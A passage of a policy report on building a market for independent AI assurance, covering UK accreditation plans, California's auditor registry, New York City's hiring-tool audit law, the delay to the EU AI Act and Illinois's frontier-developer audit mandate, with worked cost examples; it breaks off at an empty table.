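Any support may come as scientists' time rather than cash. NPL already runs a competition of this type with Innovate UK, Analysis for Innovators, in which small companies apply for projects that NPL scientists carry out. In its January announcement, NPL offered "expertise and support" to firms that develop and pilot assurance tools. Such help can improve a product, but a start-up still has to pay its own engineers.

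The UK Government's *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme* includes "AI Trust Integrity and Assurance" among its focus areas. It pays for equipment and other costs of creating an asset, but not routine running costs. An assurance firm could apply for money to build a test facility, but would then need enough customers to keep it open.

### What a public laboratory can add

Two competent testers may get different results from the same AI system, and NPL's scientists can help with this basic problem. In the supermarket example, the women's selection rate was 0.7 times the men's. With only 1,000 applications from each group, the 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data) runs from about 0.60 to 0.82. That range includes the company's floor of 0.8, so the auditor can't be quite sure that the tool's true ratio is below it.

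With 4,000 applications from each group and the same selection rates, the range would narrow to about 0.65 to 0.76, clearly below the floor. A standard test protocol could specify how many applications every auditor should use and how to report the uncertainty. Crick adds that buyers need to know how far a result applies in their own setting, where the data and the amount of human oversight may differ.

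A public laboratory could also compare the testers themselves. It might send ten firms the same hiring tool with a known bias and publish their results. If eight measured a ratio near 0.7 and two near 0.9, customers would have a reason to avoid those two. A private tester would struggle to organise such a comparison, because its rivals wouldn't trust it to mark their work.

Free methods can also help thorough auditors. In the earlier lemons example, a thorough auditor lost £9,000 on every job. If free protocols and test data cut its costs by £10,000 a job, it could stay in business.

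Official methods can also be contested, as Kaye and Dixon's review showed. A national laboratory's mistake could spread further than one company's, since many firms would copy it. NPL has reduced this risk a little by asking outsiders which testing problems the Centre should take on first, in a call for evidence with a deadline of 9 October 2026. The deadline was six months into the contract, so the Centre's first new protocols may not arrive until 2027.

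NPL could also compete with the firms it is trying to help. It already sells testing, including the facial recognition tests for the police. If the Centre's staff used public money to win routine testing jobs, they would take work from private assurance firms. DSIT could prevent this by requiring NPL to publish its protocols for free and leave routine tests to others.

A laboratory's biggest limitation is that it adds no independent evaluators by itself. A firm that downloads a free protocol still has to hire staff, get access to the system and find someone who will pay. *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, by the trade association techUK, treats measurement science as a foundation both for accountability, through procurement, insurance, incident reporting and liability, and for a profession with recognised skills and certification. On that view, the Centre supports the market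 but can't replace the parts that bring in customers and qualified people.

The Centre's contribution to frontier risk assessment will probably be narrower still, even though its research will focus on highly capable systems. The NPL scientists on the launch programme mostly work on subjects such as biometrics, data quality and uncertainty. They could help an evaluator work out how many participants a biological weapons study needs, or how confident to be in its result. But the evaluator would still need biologists and a model with its safeguards off, and the Centre's four tasks don't include assembling a team to run such tests.

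## Accreditation, certification and professional registration

A client who can't tell a careful auditor from a careless one might still pay for good work if somebody trustworthy vouched for the auditor. Free test methods don't help the client tell the two apart, because a careless firm can download the methods too. A government can arrange for somebody to vouch for the people who do the work, their methods, or the firm that employs them.

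### The three routes the UK considered

DSIT weighed all three options in its 2025 roadmap.

| | Registering individuals | Certifying processes | Accrediting firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the check | A person's skills, knowledge and experience | One method, such as a bias audit | A firm's competence, impartiality and consistency |
| Who does the check | An industry authority | A certification body | UKAS |
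| Likely delay | At least a year of groundwork before a scheme can open | Six months to a year in a similar cyber security scheme | Unclear, because few suitable standards exist |
| Main weakness | Depends on training courses that barely exist | Hard to update as methods improve | Assurance firms do very different jobs |

DSIT gives no prices for accreditation, certification or professional registration. Its evidence on delay comes from the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. In a 2021 survey that DSIT cites, approval took six months to a year on average, and many companies stayed out because of the cost. Small assurance firms would probably struggle most with a similar scheme for AI.

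Process certification has other problems. Assurance firms often combine several methods to suit one client, so a certificate for one method, such as a bias test, would cover only part of the work. Firms may also hesitate to improve a certified method if they would have to get it certified again. DSIT worried that certifying methods now could imply an expert consensus that doesn't exist.

Accrediting assurance firms is difficult because the same requirements would hardly suit both a firm that writes AI policies and one that tries to break into models. DSIT thought the most practical option for now was for an accredited certifier to check an assurance firm's management system. That would show clients that the firm works consistently, but not that its work is thorough.

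DSIT chose to begin with individuals because it considered the market too immature for process certification and accreditation. It also saw growing demand for a profession. BCS had called for a register, and the Alliance for Data Science Professionals already certified people in a neighbouring field. The UK Cyber Security Council also offered a model, with a general standard of competence and commitment and recognised specialisms within it.

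Another good reason to start with people is that a skilled auditor can drop a method that no longer works, while a certificate for that method stays the same until somebody rewrites the standard. But employers decide how much time auditors get, and a registered auditor given two days for a two-week job will still do a superficial audit.

A single exam for everyone who works in AI assurance probably wouldn't work. DSIT's research with the Alan Turing Institute found that people who audit governance need more leadership and strategy skills, while those who test systems need deeper technical knowledge. Both need to understand a system's wider effects on society. DSIT suggested starting with auditors because auditing is more mature than most other assurance work.

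### The consortium's first year

The AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium has to turn this choice into a working scheme. It launched in June 2026 with the technologist Emma McGuigan as chair, Computer Weekly reported. BCS leads the work on the profession, and NPL and AISI are responsible for innovation and measurement. techUK runs an advisory group for companies that build, buy and use AI.

Its three tasks for the first year would each help buyers in a different way:

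- A **code of ethics** could tell auditors when to turn down a job because of a conflict of interest. It will be voluntary, so somebody who breaks it will have no registration to lose.
- A **skills framework** could help a buyer write a contract. The supermarket could ask for somebody who knows both statistics and equality law, for example.
- A **map of information needs** could tell a software vendor which documents and test results an assessor will ask for, before the two sides start arguing over access.

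It is unclear whether the consortium has finished any of these tasks. In late September 2026, BCS was still making the general case for an AI profession at the ScotSoft conference (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*). The consortium has until about June 2027 to complete its first year's work.

BCS has an interest in the outcome. It wanted a register before the government chose this route, and it already offers a certificate in building AI ethically. The companies that techUK represents also have an interest in how much information assessors can demand from them. Both have useful knowledge, but officials should check that assurance firms and the public have as much influence over the results.

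### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Accreditation has moved faster for certifiers of AI management systems. UKAS assesses them against ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for organisations that certify management systems, and its staff watch them carry out real audits. In September 2025, seven certifiers, including BSI, Intertek and LRQA, were close to finishing this process, and another 12 were working on their applications. BSI appears to have received its accreditation in January 2026.

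Suppose the vendor of the supermarket's hiring tool applies to BSI for a certificate. BSI's auditors look at how the vendor sets its AI policy, assigns responsibility, assesses risks and deals with problems. Under the vendor's rules, staff must compare the selection rates of men and women before each release, and a director must approve any release with a ratio below 0.8. For the latest version, staff measured a ratio of 0.7. The director approved the release and ordered an investigation into the cause.

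The auditors may question that decision, but the vendor has followed its own rules and kept good records, so it could still get its certificate. The supermarket can then conclude that somebody measured the bias and somebody senior took responsibility for it, but not that the tool treats women fairly. Conversely, if the staff had skipped the test, the auditors should have reported a failure even if the tool was fair.

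A certificate for a frontier developer would have the same limits. The auditors could confirm that the developer's rules require testing a model for biological weapons risks before release and that a test report exists. They wouldn't repeat the test or judge whether the testers had tried hard enough to get dangerous answers out of the model.

Certification is also limited by how often audits take place. Certificates of this type normally last three years, with a shorter audit each year in between. A developer that releases a new model every two months would release about six between audits.

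A buyer should check that UKAS has accredited the certifier, read which parts of the company the certificate covers, and ask for the test results. UKAS's online service, CertCheck, helps with checking accreditation. The accreditation covers only BSI's certification of management systems, so buyers shouldn't assume that UKAS has also approved BSI's algorithm tests.

### California's registry of AI auditors

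California has put legal duties on auditors. On 9 September 2026, its governor signed two laws, one of which creates a public registry. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without being on that registry. A covered audit is one that assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law, according to the statute text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

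The final law is broader than the original 2025 version, which, according to a California Assembly analysis, covered only audits that a state statute required. A vendor that hires someone to check its controls against state law will need a registered auditor even if no statute requires the audit.

Almost any person or company that assesses AI for others can apply to be listed on the registry. Applicants must list the laws they audit against, any certifications they hold and the standards they use, and give reasons to think their methods are accurate. They don't have to pass an exam or prove their competence in advance. The state must also post a notice on the registry that it doesn't endorse anyone listed.

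The law has stricter rules on how auditors behave once they are on the registry:

- They can't audit a company if they have a financial or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Reasonable payment for the audit itself is allowed.
- They can't assess a system or control that they designed, built or operated for the client.
- Nobody working on an audit may look for a job with the client until the audit is over.
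- A firm can't assign anybody who had major responsibility for the audited subject at the client in the previous 12 months.
- The team must have enough expertise between them for the job.

An earlier draft of the law would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final law lets them start negotiating for a job the day after they finish, so an auditor who hopes for a well-paid job at an AI company may still have a reason to judge it leniently.

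The auditor has to describe the audit's limits in the report, including any important gaps in access. This could be one of the law's most useful rules, because a buyer who reads that the auditor saw only policy documents will know not to treat the report as evidence about the model. But the auditor has to give the report only to the client, so other buyers will need to ask for it.

If somebody reports a registered auditor for breaking these rules, the Government Operations Agency may investigate. It can remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general, after giving the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. A removed auditor can no longer sell covered audits. Licensed accountants meet most of the law's reporting and independence rules by following their own professional standards, and complaints about them go to the California Board of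 Accountancy instead.

The system depends heavily on complaints. A client that wanted an easy audit has no reason to complain about getting one, and the public will rarely know enough to complain. The auditor's own staff are the most likely source of complaints, and the law protects them from retaliation. The agency doesn't have to inspect a sample of audits for unreported bad work.

### California's independent verification organizations

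The other law deals with expertise more directly. By 1 January 2028, the same agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Companies, universities and non-profits can all apply, according to the statute text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of a system, choose suitable measures and employ enough technical experts. An IVO may accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, but the fees can't depend on the result, and the IVO must not rely on that company for its operations or management. The agency will also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation, for example if it lied in its application, had a conflict of interest or failed to protect sensitive data from hackers.

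Because nobody has to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), the designation will help buyers who already want an assessment but won't create many new buyers by itself.

The legislature removed two ambitious ideas from earlier drafts. One draft included audits against an "advanced safety standard" as well as audits of legal compliance, according to a California Assembly analysis. Under an even earlier version, if a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise, as CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records. Under the final law, an audit counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

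Dropping this presumption was sensible because methods are still developing. Legal protection would have given developers a strong financial reason to seek the most lenient certifier, and a mistaken certificate could have left an injured person without compensation.

### An auditor of auditors

Neither California law creates a body that routinely inspects audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for the most advanced developers, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The United States created the PCAOB after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron to supervise the firms that audit companies listed on the stock market.

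The AI version would be a non-profit with legal powers. Governments would approve its standards, but it could pay more than a government department to compete for technical staff. It would accredit auditors, examine the quality of their work, fine them for serious violations and take away their accreditation if necessary. It would also work out the details of the proposed AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit supports.

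An inspector could give a different auditor the same access and ask them to repeat the audit. In the biological weapons example, another team of biologists could test the same model. If they found that the model helped people much more than the original auditor reported, the inspector would have good evidence of a problem. Repeating an audit is expensive, but it checks the quality of the work rather than the paperwork.

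Brundage and colleagues propose a tiered accreditation programme. The basic accreditation would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and holders could add endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity or cyber security. Organisations would qualify through their accredited staff and their quality management. People without accreditation could still help with limited tasks, such as technical analysis, so that the rules don't shut out academics and newcomers.

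This would give buyers much more information than California's registry. Someone looking for an evaluator to run a biological weapons test could see who had the relevant endorsement, while the registry would show only how auditors describe their own methods.

Legislators would have to pass laws giving the proposed body its powers, and it would compete with frontier developers for skilled inspectors. The AI or auditing industry could also gain too much influence over it. Brundage and colleagues would reduce that risk with outside board members and varied funding, and would let several governments appoint and remove members. Until such a body exists, they want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public reports on audit quality. These reports could include tests of whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

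Some of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate frontier models, such as METR and Apollo Research. They know the practical problems well, but their employers could benefit from rules that make accreditation valuable.

### Whether an imperfect badge helps

At a hearing on an earlier draft of AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce called the proposed registry of AI auditors "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging them. It warned that the registry would encourage poor audits and create distrust, according to Citizen Portal. A supporter from the Transparency Coalition replied that businesses couldn't work without audited financial statements, and that registered AI auditors could provide similar confidence. The philanthropic organisation Omidyar Network (2026) backed both bills, while the Business Software Alliance (2025), a trade group, opposed AB 1405.

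The comparison with financial statements is only partly convincing, because financial auditors have detailed accounting rules to check against and AI auditors often don't. The final law requires AI auditors to follow recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

An imperfect signal can still be useful. In the earlier lemons example, half the auditors did thorough audits (cost £40,000, value £50,000) and half did superficial ones (cost £10,000, value £12,000). Suppose an official badge goes to 90% of the thorough auditors and some of the superficial ones. The table shows how much a client would offer an auditor with the badge.

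| Superficial auditors who get the badge | Badge holders who are thorough | Client's offer | Thorough auditor's result per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| No badge exists | 50% | £31,000 | −£9,000 |
| 60% | 60% | £34,800 | −£5,200 |
| 30% | 75% | £40,500 | +£500 |
| 10% | 90% | £46,200 | +£6,200 |

A badge that excludes 70% of superficial auditors is just enough to rescue the market, even though a quarter of its holders do poor work, but one that excludes only 40% is not enough. A badge can also do harm if clients trust it too much. A client who pays the full £50,000 because of the 30% badge loses £9,500 on average.

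The badge also attracts superficial auditors. In the 30% case, one who gets it earns £30,500 on every job, much more than a thorough auditor does. Such firms will work hard to pass the test, and a test that worked in its first year may let most of them through by its third. This is a strong reason to inspect finished audits, as Brundage and colleagues propose, instead of relying on an entry exam.

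The strength of the objection that badges favour large firms depends on the badge's cost. If a badge costs £30,000 a year, a firm with 200 jobs a year pays £150 per job, while a specialist with five pays £6,000. With the 30% badge, thorough work remains profitable for the large firm, but the specialist loses £5,500 per job. With the 10% badge, the specialist makes a profit of £200. A cheap badge that lets most superficial auditors through wouldn't help small firms much, because clients wouldn't pay extra for it.

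California's fees could be in a similar range. The state agency expected an earlier version of the registry to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If 200 auditors split that cost equally, each would pay $25,000 to $50,000 a year. The law only caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the system, so the state could charge less and pay the rest itself.

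The UK could do the same for small firms. Paying a £30,000 fee for each of the 84 specialists in DSIT's survey would cost about £2.5 million a year. Officials could limit the support to a firm's first two years and to firms that pass.

Without an official badge, clients who can't judge quality often choose a famous name or the company they used last time, so refusing to create one can also favour incumbents over small firms. Officials should instead recognise only what assessors can already check reliably. For everyday compliance, that includes whether an auditor is independent, has the relevant skills, and gets results similar to another auditor's on the same system. Officials should set an expiry date for every badge and leave auditors free to change their methods if they explain why.

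Frontier risk assessment needs a different approach for now because the methods change quickly and only a few organisations can do the work. A government with its own technical team, such as AISI, could repeat part of an evaluator's tests and publish whether the results agreed. That would give outsiders useful evidence about the evaluator several years before a full accreditation system could be ready.

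## Creating paying customers through procurement, insurance and law

An accredited firm with good methods still needs customers. Suppose an assurance firm employs five specialists at £100,000 a year each and charges £20,000 to audit a hiring tool. It has to sell 25 audits a year to cover their wages. If it sells ten, it loses £300,000 a year. A £125,000 grant, about the size of those in the Fairness Innovation Challenge, would cut the first year's loss to £175,000, but the firm would still close once its savings ran out, and its staff would take their experience elsewhere.

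Governments can create customers for AI assessors by requiring assessments of the AI they buy, encouraging insurers to reward companies whose systems have been assessed, or passing a law that obliges companies to hire an assessor.

### Requiring assessments in government contracts

A government department can refuse to buy an AI product that no independent assessor has examined. The wording of the tender largely determines what kind of assessment vendors then pay for. If the department asks only for "evidence of AI assurance", a vendor can send a management certificate or a short report from a friendly consultant. A department that wants a tool for ranking job applicants could ask for something more specific:

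- a test of accuracy and bias on the version it will actually use;
- results from at least 4,000 past applications from men and 4,000 from women, along with the vendor's own test records;
- an assessor who has no stake in the vendor and has tested similar tools before;
- a new test after any major update.

The total cost of assessments also depends on when departments require them. If six vendors bid and each must bring a £20,000 assessment, they spend £120,000 between them, and small vendors may not bid at all. If only the winner needs one, the cost is £20,000, but assessors lose five potential customers. A reasonable compromise is to test the winner's tool before the contract starts and turn to the runner-up if it fails. Departments could also agree on common wording for the requirement, so that vendors can use one report in several tenders.

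The UK already uses its purchasing power this way in cyber security. Since 2014, suppliers have needed a Cyber Essentials certificate for many central government contracts that involve personal data or certain IT services. For the basic certificate, a company answers questions about its defences, such as firewalls and software updates, and a certification body reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the company's systems. The scheme gives certifiers regular customers, but most of those customers need only a fairly basic check.

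The UK's plans for AI procurement were weaker. In November 2024, the government announced AI Management Essentials, a free self-assessment tool, and said it was looking to embed it in procurement policy "in the medium term", according to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace*. Requiring it might improve how suppliers manage AI, but they could complete the assessment without hiring an outside evaluator.

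Governments also have to know what AI they are using, because a department that doesn't know a product contains AI won't ask for an AI assessment when it renews the contract. New York City relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, and some of its risk assessments of those tools are voluntary, according to City & State New York's (2026) coverage of a review by the state comptroller, who audits public bodies. The city said it was reviewing the comptroller's recommendations.

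Brundage and colleagues want governments to require frontier AI audits in their contracts too, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence. This would work best on developers that earn a lot from government. In the earlier example, a frontier assessment cost £5 million. A developer with a 20% profit margin would make £10 million on a £50 million contract, enough to pay for the assessment. It would make only £2 million on a £10 million contract, so it would do better not to bid.

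Some developers sell mainly to consumers and private businesses, and can ignore public tenders. Others reach government through software companies that build products on their models, and those companies usually can't give an assessor access to the model itself. A department may also want a particular model so much that it drops the assessment requirement.

### What insurers can and can't price

An insurer cares about the quality of an assessment because it pays when the system fails. In the earlier example, a faulty hiring tool would cost the supermarket £1.5 million, and an audit cut the chance of this from 10% to 5%. The audit therefore reduces the insurer's expected payout from £150,000 to £75,000. If the insurer adds a fifth for its costs and profit, it can charge £180,000 without an audit and £90,000 with one. The supermarket spends £20,000 on the audit and saves £90,000 on its premium.

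Insurers could also help to solve the lemons problem. An insurer with 1,000 such customers would expect about 100 claims a year without audits and 50 with them. It could soon see which auditors' clients made the fewest claims, and stop giving discounts for audits by the others. It would have to interpret the differences carefully, because cautious companies may both hire better auditors and make fewer mistakes, but it would have much better evidence than a single client has.

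This doesn't work for rare catastrophes. The frontier model in the earlier example had a 5 in 10,000 chance of contributing to a disaster. If developers released 12 such models a year, the insurer would expect about one disaster every 170 years, so it couldn't learn from its claims whether assessments help.

The size of the loss is another problem. No insurer could pay out £1 trillion, so insurers would cap the cover, perhaps at £1 billion. An assessment that lowers the chance of disaster by 1 in 10,000 would then save the insurer only £100,000 on average, so the insurer wouldn't offer a discount anywhere near the assessment's £5 million price. But frontier developers also have smaller, more frequent losses, such as leaks of customer data, and insurers could reasonably ask for checks on those.

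In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began selling liability cover for AI failures with underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. It assesses a customer's system before insuring it, so each policy requires an assessment. However, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026.

AI exclusions in insurance policies can help or hurt assurance firms. When an ordinary business policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer may never look at the customer's AI systems. An exclusion forces the customer to notice the gap in cover. The customer may then buy a separate AI policy and the assessment that comes with it, or go without cover.

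Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' outstanding requests about exclusions, and to require frontier companies that sell to them to hold explicit cover for AI risks. Two of the co-authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which would probably gain from this insurance requirement. The requirement could still be useful for creating demand for checks on ordinary failures. For catastrophic risks, however, developers could meet it with a capped policy and a fairly shallow assessment.

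### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Legal duties can apply to companies that have no interest in government contracts or insurance discounts. The best-studied example is New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023 and covers the same kind of hiring tool as the supermarket's. Employers can use such a tool only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

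The auditor calculates the same ratio as in the supermarket example, for both sex and ethnicity. The law sets no pass mark, so it does not stop an employer from continuing to use a tool that scores 0.5. Cen and Alur (2024) observe in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

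*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested how many employers complied. The researchers trained 155 Cornell University students to search for audits as a determined job applicant might. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, the students checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then verified the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

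| | Employers | Published an audit | Published a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

These figures don't show that 95% of employers broke the law. An employer might not use a hiring tool, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover the one it uses. The city's definition covers only tools that an employer relies on alone, weighs more heavily than any other factor, or uses to overrule other conclusions, including those of its staff, so two employers can use the same software and have different duties. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them.

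Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the others were required to. The sample also leans towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the share may have been different among, say, warehouses and restaurants. The students also searched only four months after the law took effect.

The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits were below 0.8, the threshold in the US four-fifths rule. Yet in interviews for a related study, people in the audit industry said many or even most tools on the market fall below it. Several audit firms said clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it.

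That decision can make financial sense. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 for a full year. If an audit costs $20,000, an employer that cares only about money will buy and publish one if it thinks it has at least a 4% chance of paying the full fine. But a bad result could help rejected applicants sue. If publishing adds $30,000 in expected legal costs, the chance of the full fine has to be at least 9%. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers avoided the problem by giving up hiring tools. That may protect applicants from biased tools, but it also leaves auditors with fewer customers.

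A larger search a year later found more audits, but still not many. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, and found 116 in 44 reports. These included audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, although nearly all Fortune 500 companies use software to manage job applications. Such software doesn't always rank applicants, so the law may not cover all of it.

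The law seems to have created a very small market, even though it was the first of its kind in the world and applies in a city with millions of workers. Assuming each of the 116 audits cost $20,000, they would be worth about $1.7 million a year, enough to employ perhaps a dozen specialists. The real figure could be higher because of unpublished audits, or lower because one report often covers several audits.

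The audits were also incomplete. Gerchick and colleagues identified missing information about applicants as one problem. Suppose an auditor knows the sex of 2,000 applicants, and the tool shortlisted 300 of 1,000 men and 250 of 1,000 women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.83. Another 400 applicants left the question blank, and the tool shortlisted 60 of them. If half of the 400 were women, but only 10 of the 60 shortlisted were women, the true ratio is 0.74. The employer can publish 0.83 and still follow the rules.

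Once a law prescribes a fixed set of calculations, firms also have a reason to automate them. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino of the audit firm Eticas describe software they built to cut their firm's broader audit down to what the New York law requires. This makes audits cheaper for employers and the published ratios easier to compare. But the firm with the lowest price will win most of the work, and it has little reason to examine anything the law leaves out.

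### How the city enforced its law

In a December 2025 audit, the state comptroller called the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". The city relied mainly on complaints. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

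The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how employers published the results. The department's reviewers had not followed its formal procedure or consulted the city's technology office.

All 32 companies in the review had published at least something, so it provides no evidence about the missing customers, who are the employers that should have bought an audit and didn't.

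The department fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and more thorough reviews. But it declined to create a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, citing limited resources. The law firm DLA Piper expects stricter enforcement. That seems likely for employers that publish poor audits, but much less likely for those that publish none.

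An official who wants a law like this to create customers should fund enforcement as well as assurance firms. A public register of audits would help, since the students looking for audits clicked through an average of 19 pages per search. The regulator could also ask software vendors which employers use their hiring tools and check that list against the register.

### The EU's missing customers

The EU AI Act covers far more companies than New York's law, but it requires only some of them to use outside assessors. Developers of hiring tools, which the Act treats as high-risk, can check their own compliance. Systems that may need an outside assessment include those for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, and those that infer people's emotions. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* explains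 that software that only confirms a person's claimed identity isn't in this group.

For the systems that do need one, the assessor reviews the technical documents and the company's quality management and, where relevant, examines the model and its data. The assessor must be a "notified body", an organisation that a member state has designated for this work. A vendor that needs this approval can't sell in the EU without it, which is a stronger incentive than New York's fines.

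These rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 EU legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027. An assurance firm that had hired five specialists at £100,000 a year each to be ready for the original date would have to pay them about £670,000 over the 16 extra months, while many of its expected customers had no legal reason to buy. A large certifier can move such staff to other work, but a start-up may have to let them go.

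One argument for the delay was that some major certifiers were not ready either. BSI launched its biometric assessment as a pilot in October 2026, while it was still working towards becoming a notified body. DEKRA, a German testing company, had received accreditation for this work in March but hadn't announced its designation. If the law had applied in August with few assessors available, vendors with good products could have waited months for approval.

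Until then, certifiers can sell help with preparation. Some vendors will buy it early to avoid a queue in late 2027, but others will wait in case legislators move the date again. Officials could reduce this waiting by starting with a small group of systems on a date they are confident of keeping. They could also give temporary support to firms that hired staff for a deadline that was later moved.

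### How many customers Illinois creates

Illinois has gone further than the EU with the most advanced models. On 6 July 2026, its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

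These thresholds give developers much less leeway than New York's definition, because the state can check computing power and revenue. They also leave very few customers. The law firm Akerman estimates that the law reaches "perhaps a dozen companies", including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

That means about 12 audits a year. The whole market would be worth $6 million a year if each audit were a basic check of documents and controls costing $500,000, or $36 million if each were a thorough audit costing $3 million. Both prices are guesses, since nobody has yet done one of these audits.

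Each developer needs only one audit a year, however many models it trains. More models would mean more work in each audit, but the number of customers would grow only if more companies crossed both thresholds.

The auditor's main job is to check whether the developer has followed the law, including its own published safety framework. In the biological weapons example, a framework might commit the developer to a test with 100 participants before each release. The auditor can check that the test took place and that the developer summarised it accurately. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does not clearly require the auditor to repeat the test or decide whether 100 participants were enough.

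The Act could still create some demand for deeper work:

- A developer's framework has to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A developer could describe a very modest role for them, but it would have to do so in public.
- Before it releases a new model, a large developer must publish how far outside evaluators were involved.
- Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Since the audit covers this rule, an ambitious auditor could ask to test a model before accepting the developer's claims about it.

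Auditors also get a legal right to all the materials they reasonably need, although the developer can make them read sensitive documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes. This right addresses part of the access problem that grants can't solve. Auditors must have technical expertise in frontier AI safety on their team or under contract, which should give specialist evaluators some work even if a large accounting firm wins the main contract.

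A developer that doesn't hire an auditor faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These sums are small for a company with $500 million in revenue, and the first penalty could be less than the price of a thorough audit. But the list of developers is short, so one that skips its audit can't hide as easily as a New York employer can. Developers have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, so journalists and rivals will notice if one is missing.

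The Ada Lovelace Institute had expected that a political turn towards deregulation would remove compliance as a reason to buy assurance. The EU's delay fits that prediction, but the Illinois bill doesn't. It passed the state's senate by 52 votes to 5 and its house by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the bill as part of a wider shift from asking companies to document their risk management to making them show that it works.

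Federal action is probably the main threat to demand from these 12 customers. The Trump administration strongly opposes state laws on AI developers, and Congress could override the Illinois law before 2028. Federal legislation could also strengthen demand. The Illinois law lets developers comply by following federal rules instead, but only if those rules require at least roughly equivalent audits. Assurance firms shouldn't hire many people for the Illinois work until they know which rules will apply.

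### Minimum audits and willing customers

New York's experience fits a broader warning from Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, he argues that companies tend to do the minimum when the law requires an assessment, which can make it harder for assessors to win support inside a company for deeper changes.

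Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, has the opposite worry, that a company will volunteer for testing mainly to reassure the public. She told the same outlet that strong legal requirements can prevent this. Both concerns are reasonable. A company that volunteers may give its assessor far more access than any law requires, but it can also end the testing as soon as the results become embarrassing.

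On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. A company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty.

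Five of the six companies are also on Akerman's list for the Illinois law, so the accord adds few new customers. Its main effect on the market could be to bring some audits forward from 2028. It can't do much about developers that didn't sign, who may be the ones that most need an outside check.

Ordinary businesses also volunteer for assessment. In October 2026, BSI launched a test for chatbots and other applications built on large language models, and a certificate for managing the risks of individual AI products. BSI cites a survey in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation had validated them. BSI sells that validation, and the figure doesn't show how many of them would pay for it.

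| Source of demand | Likely customers | What they tend to buy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
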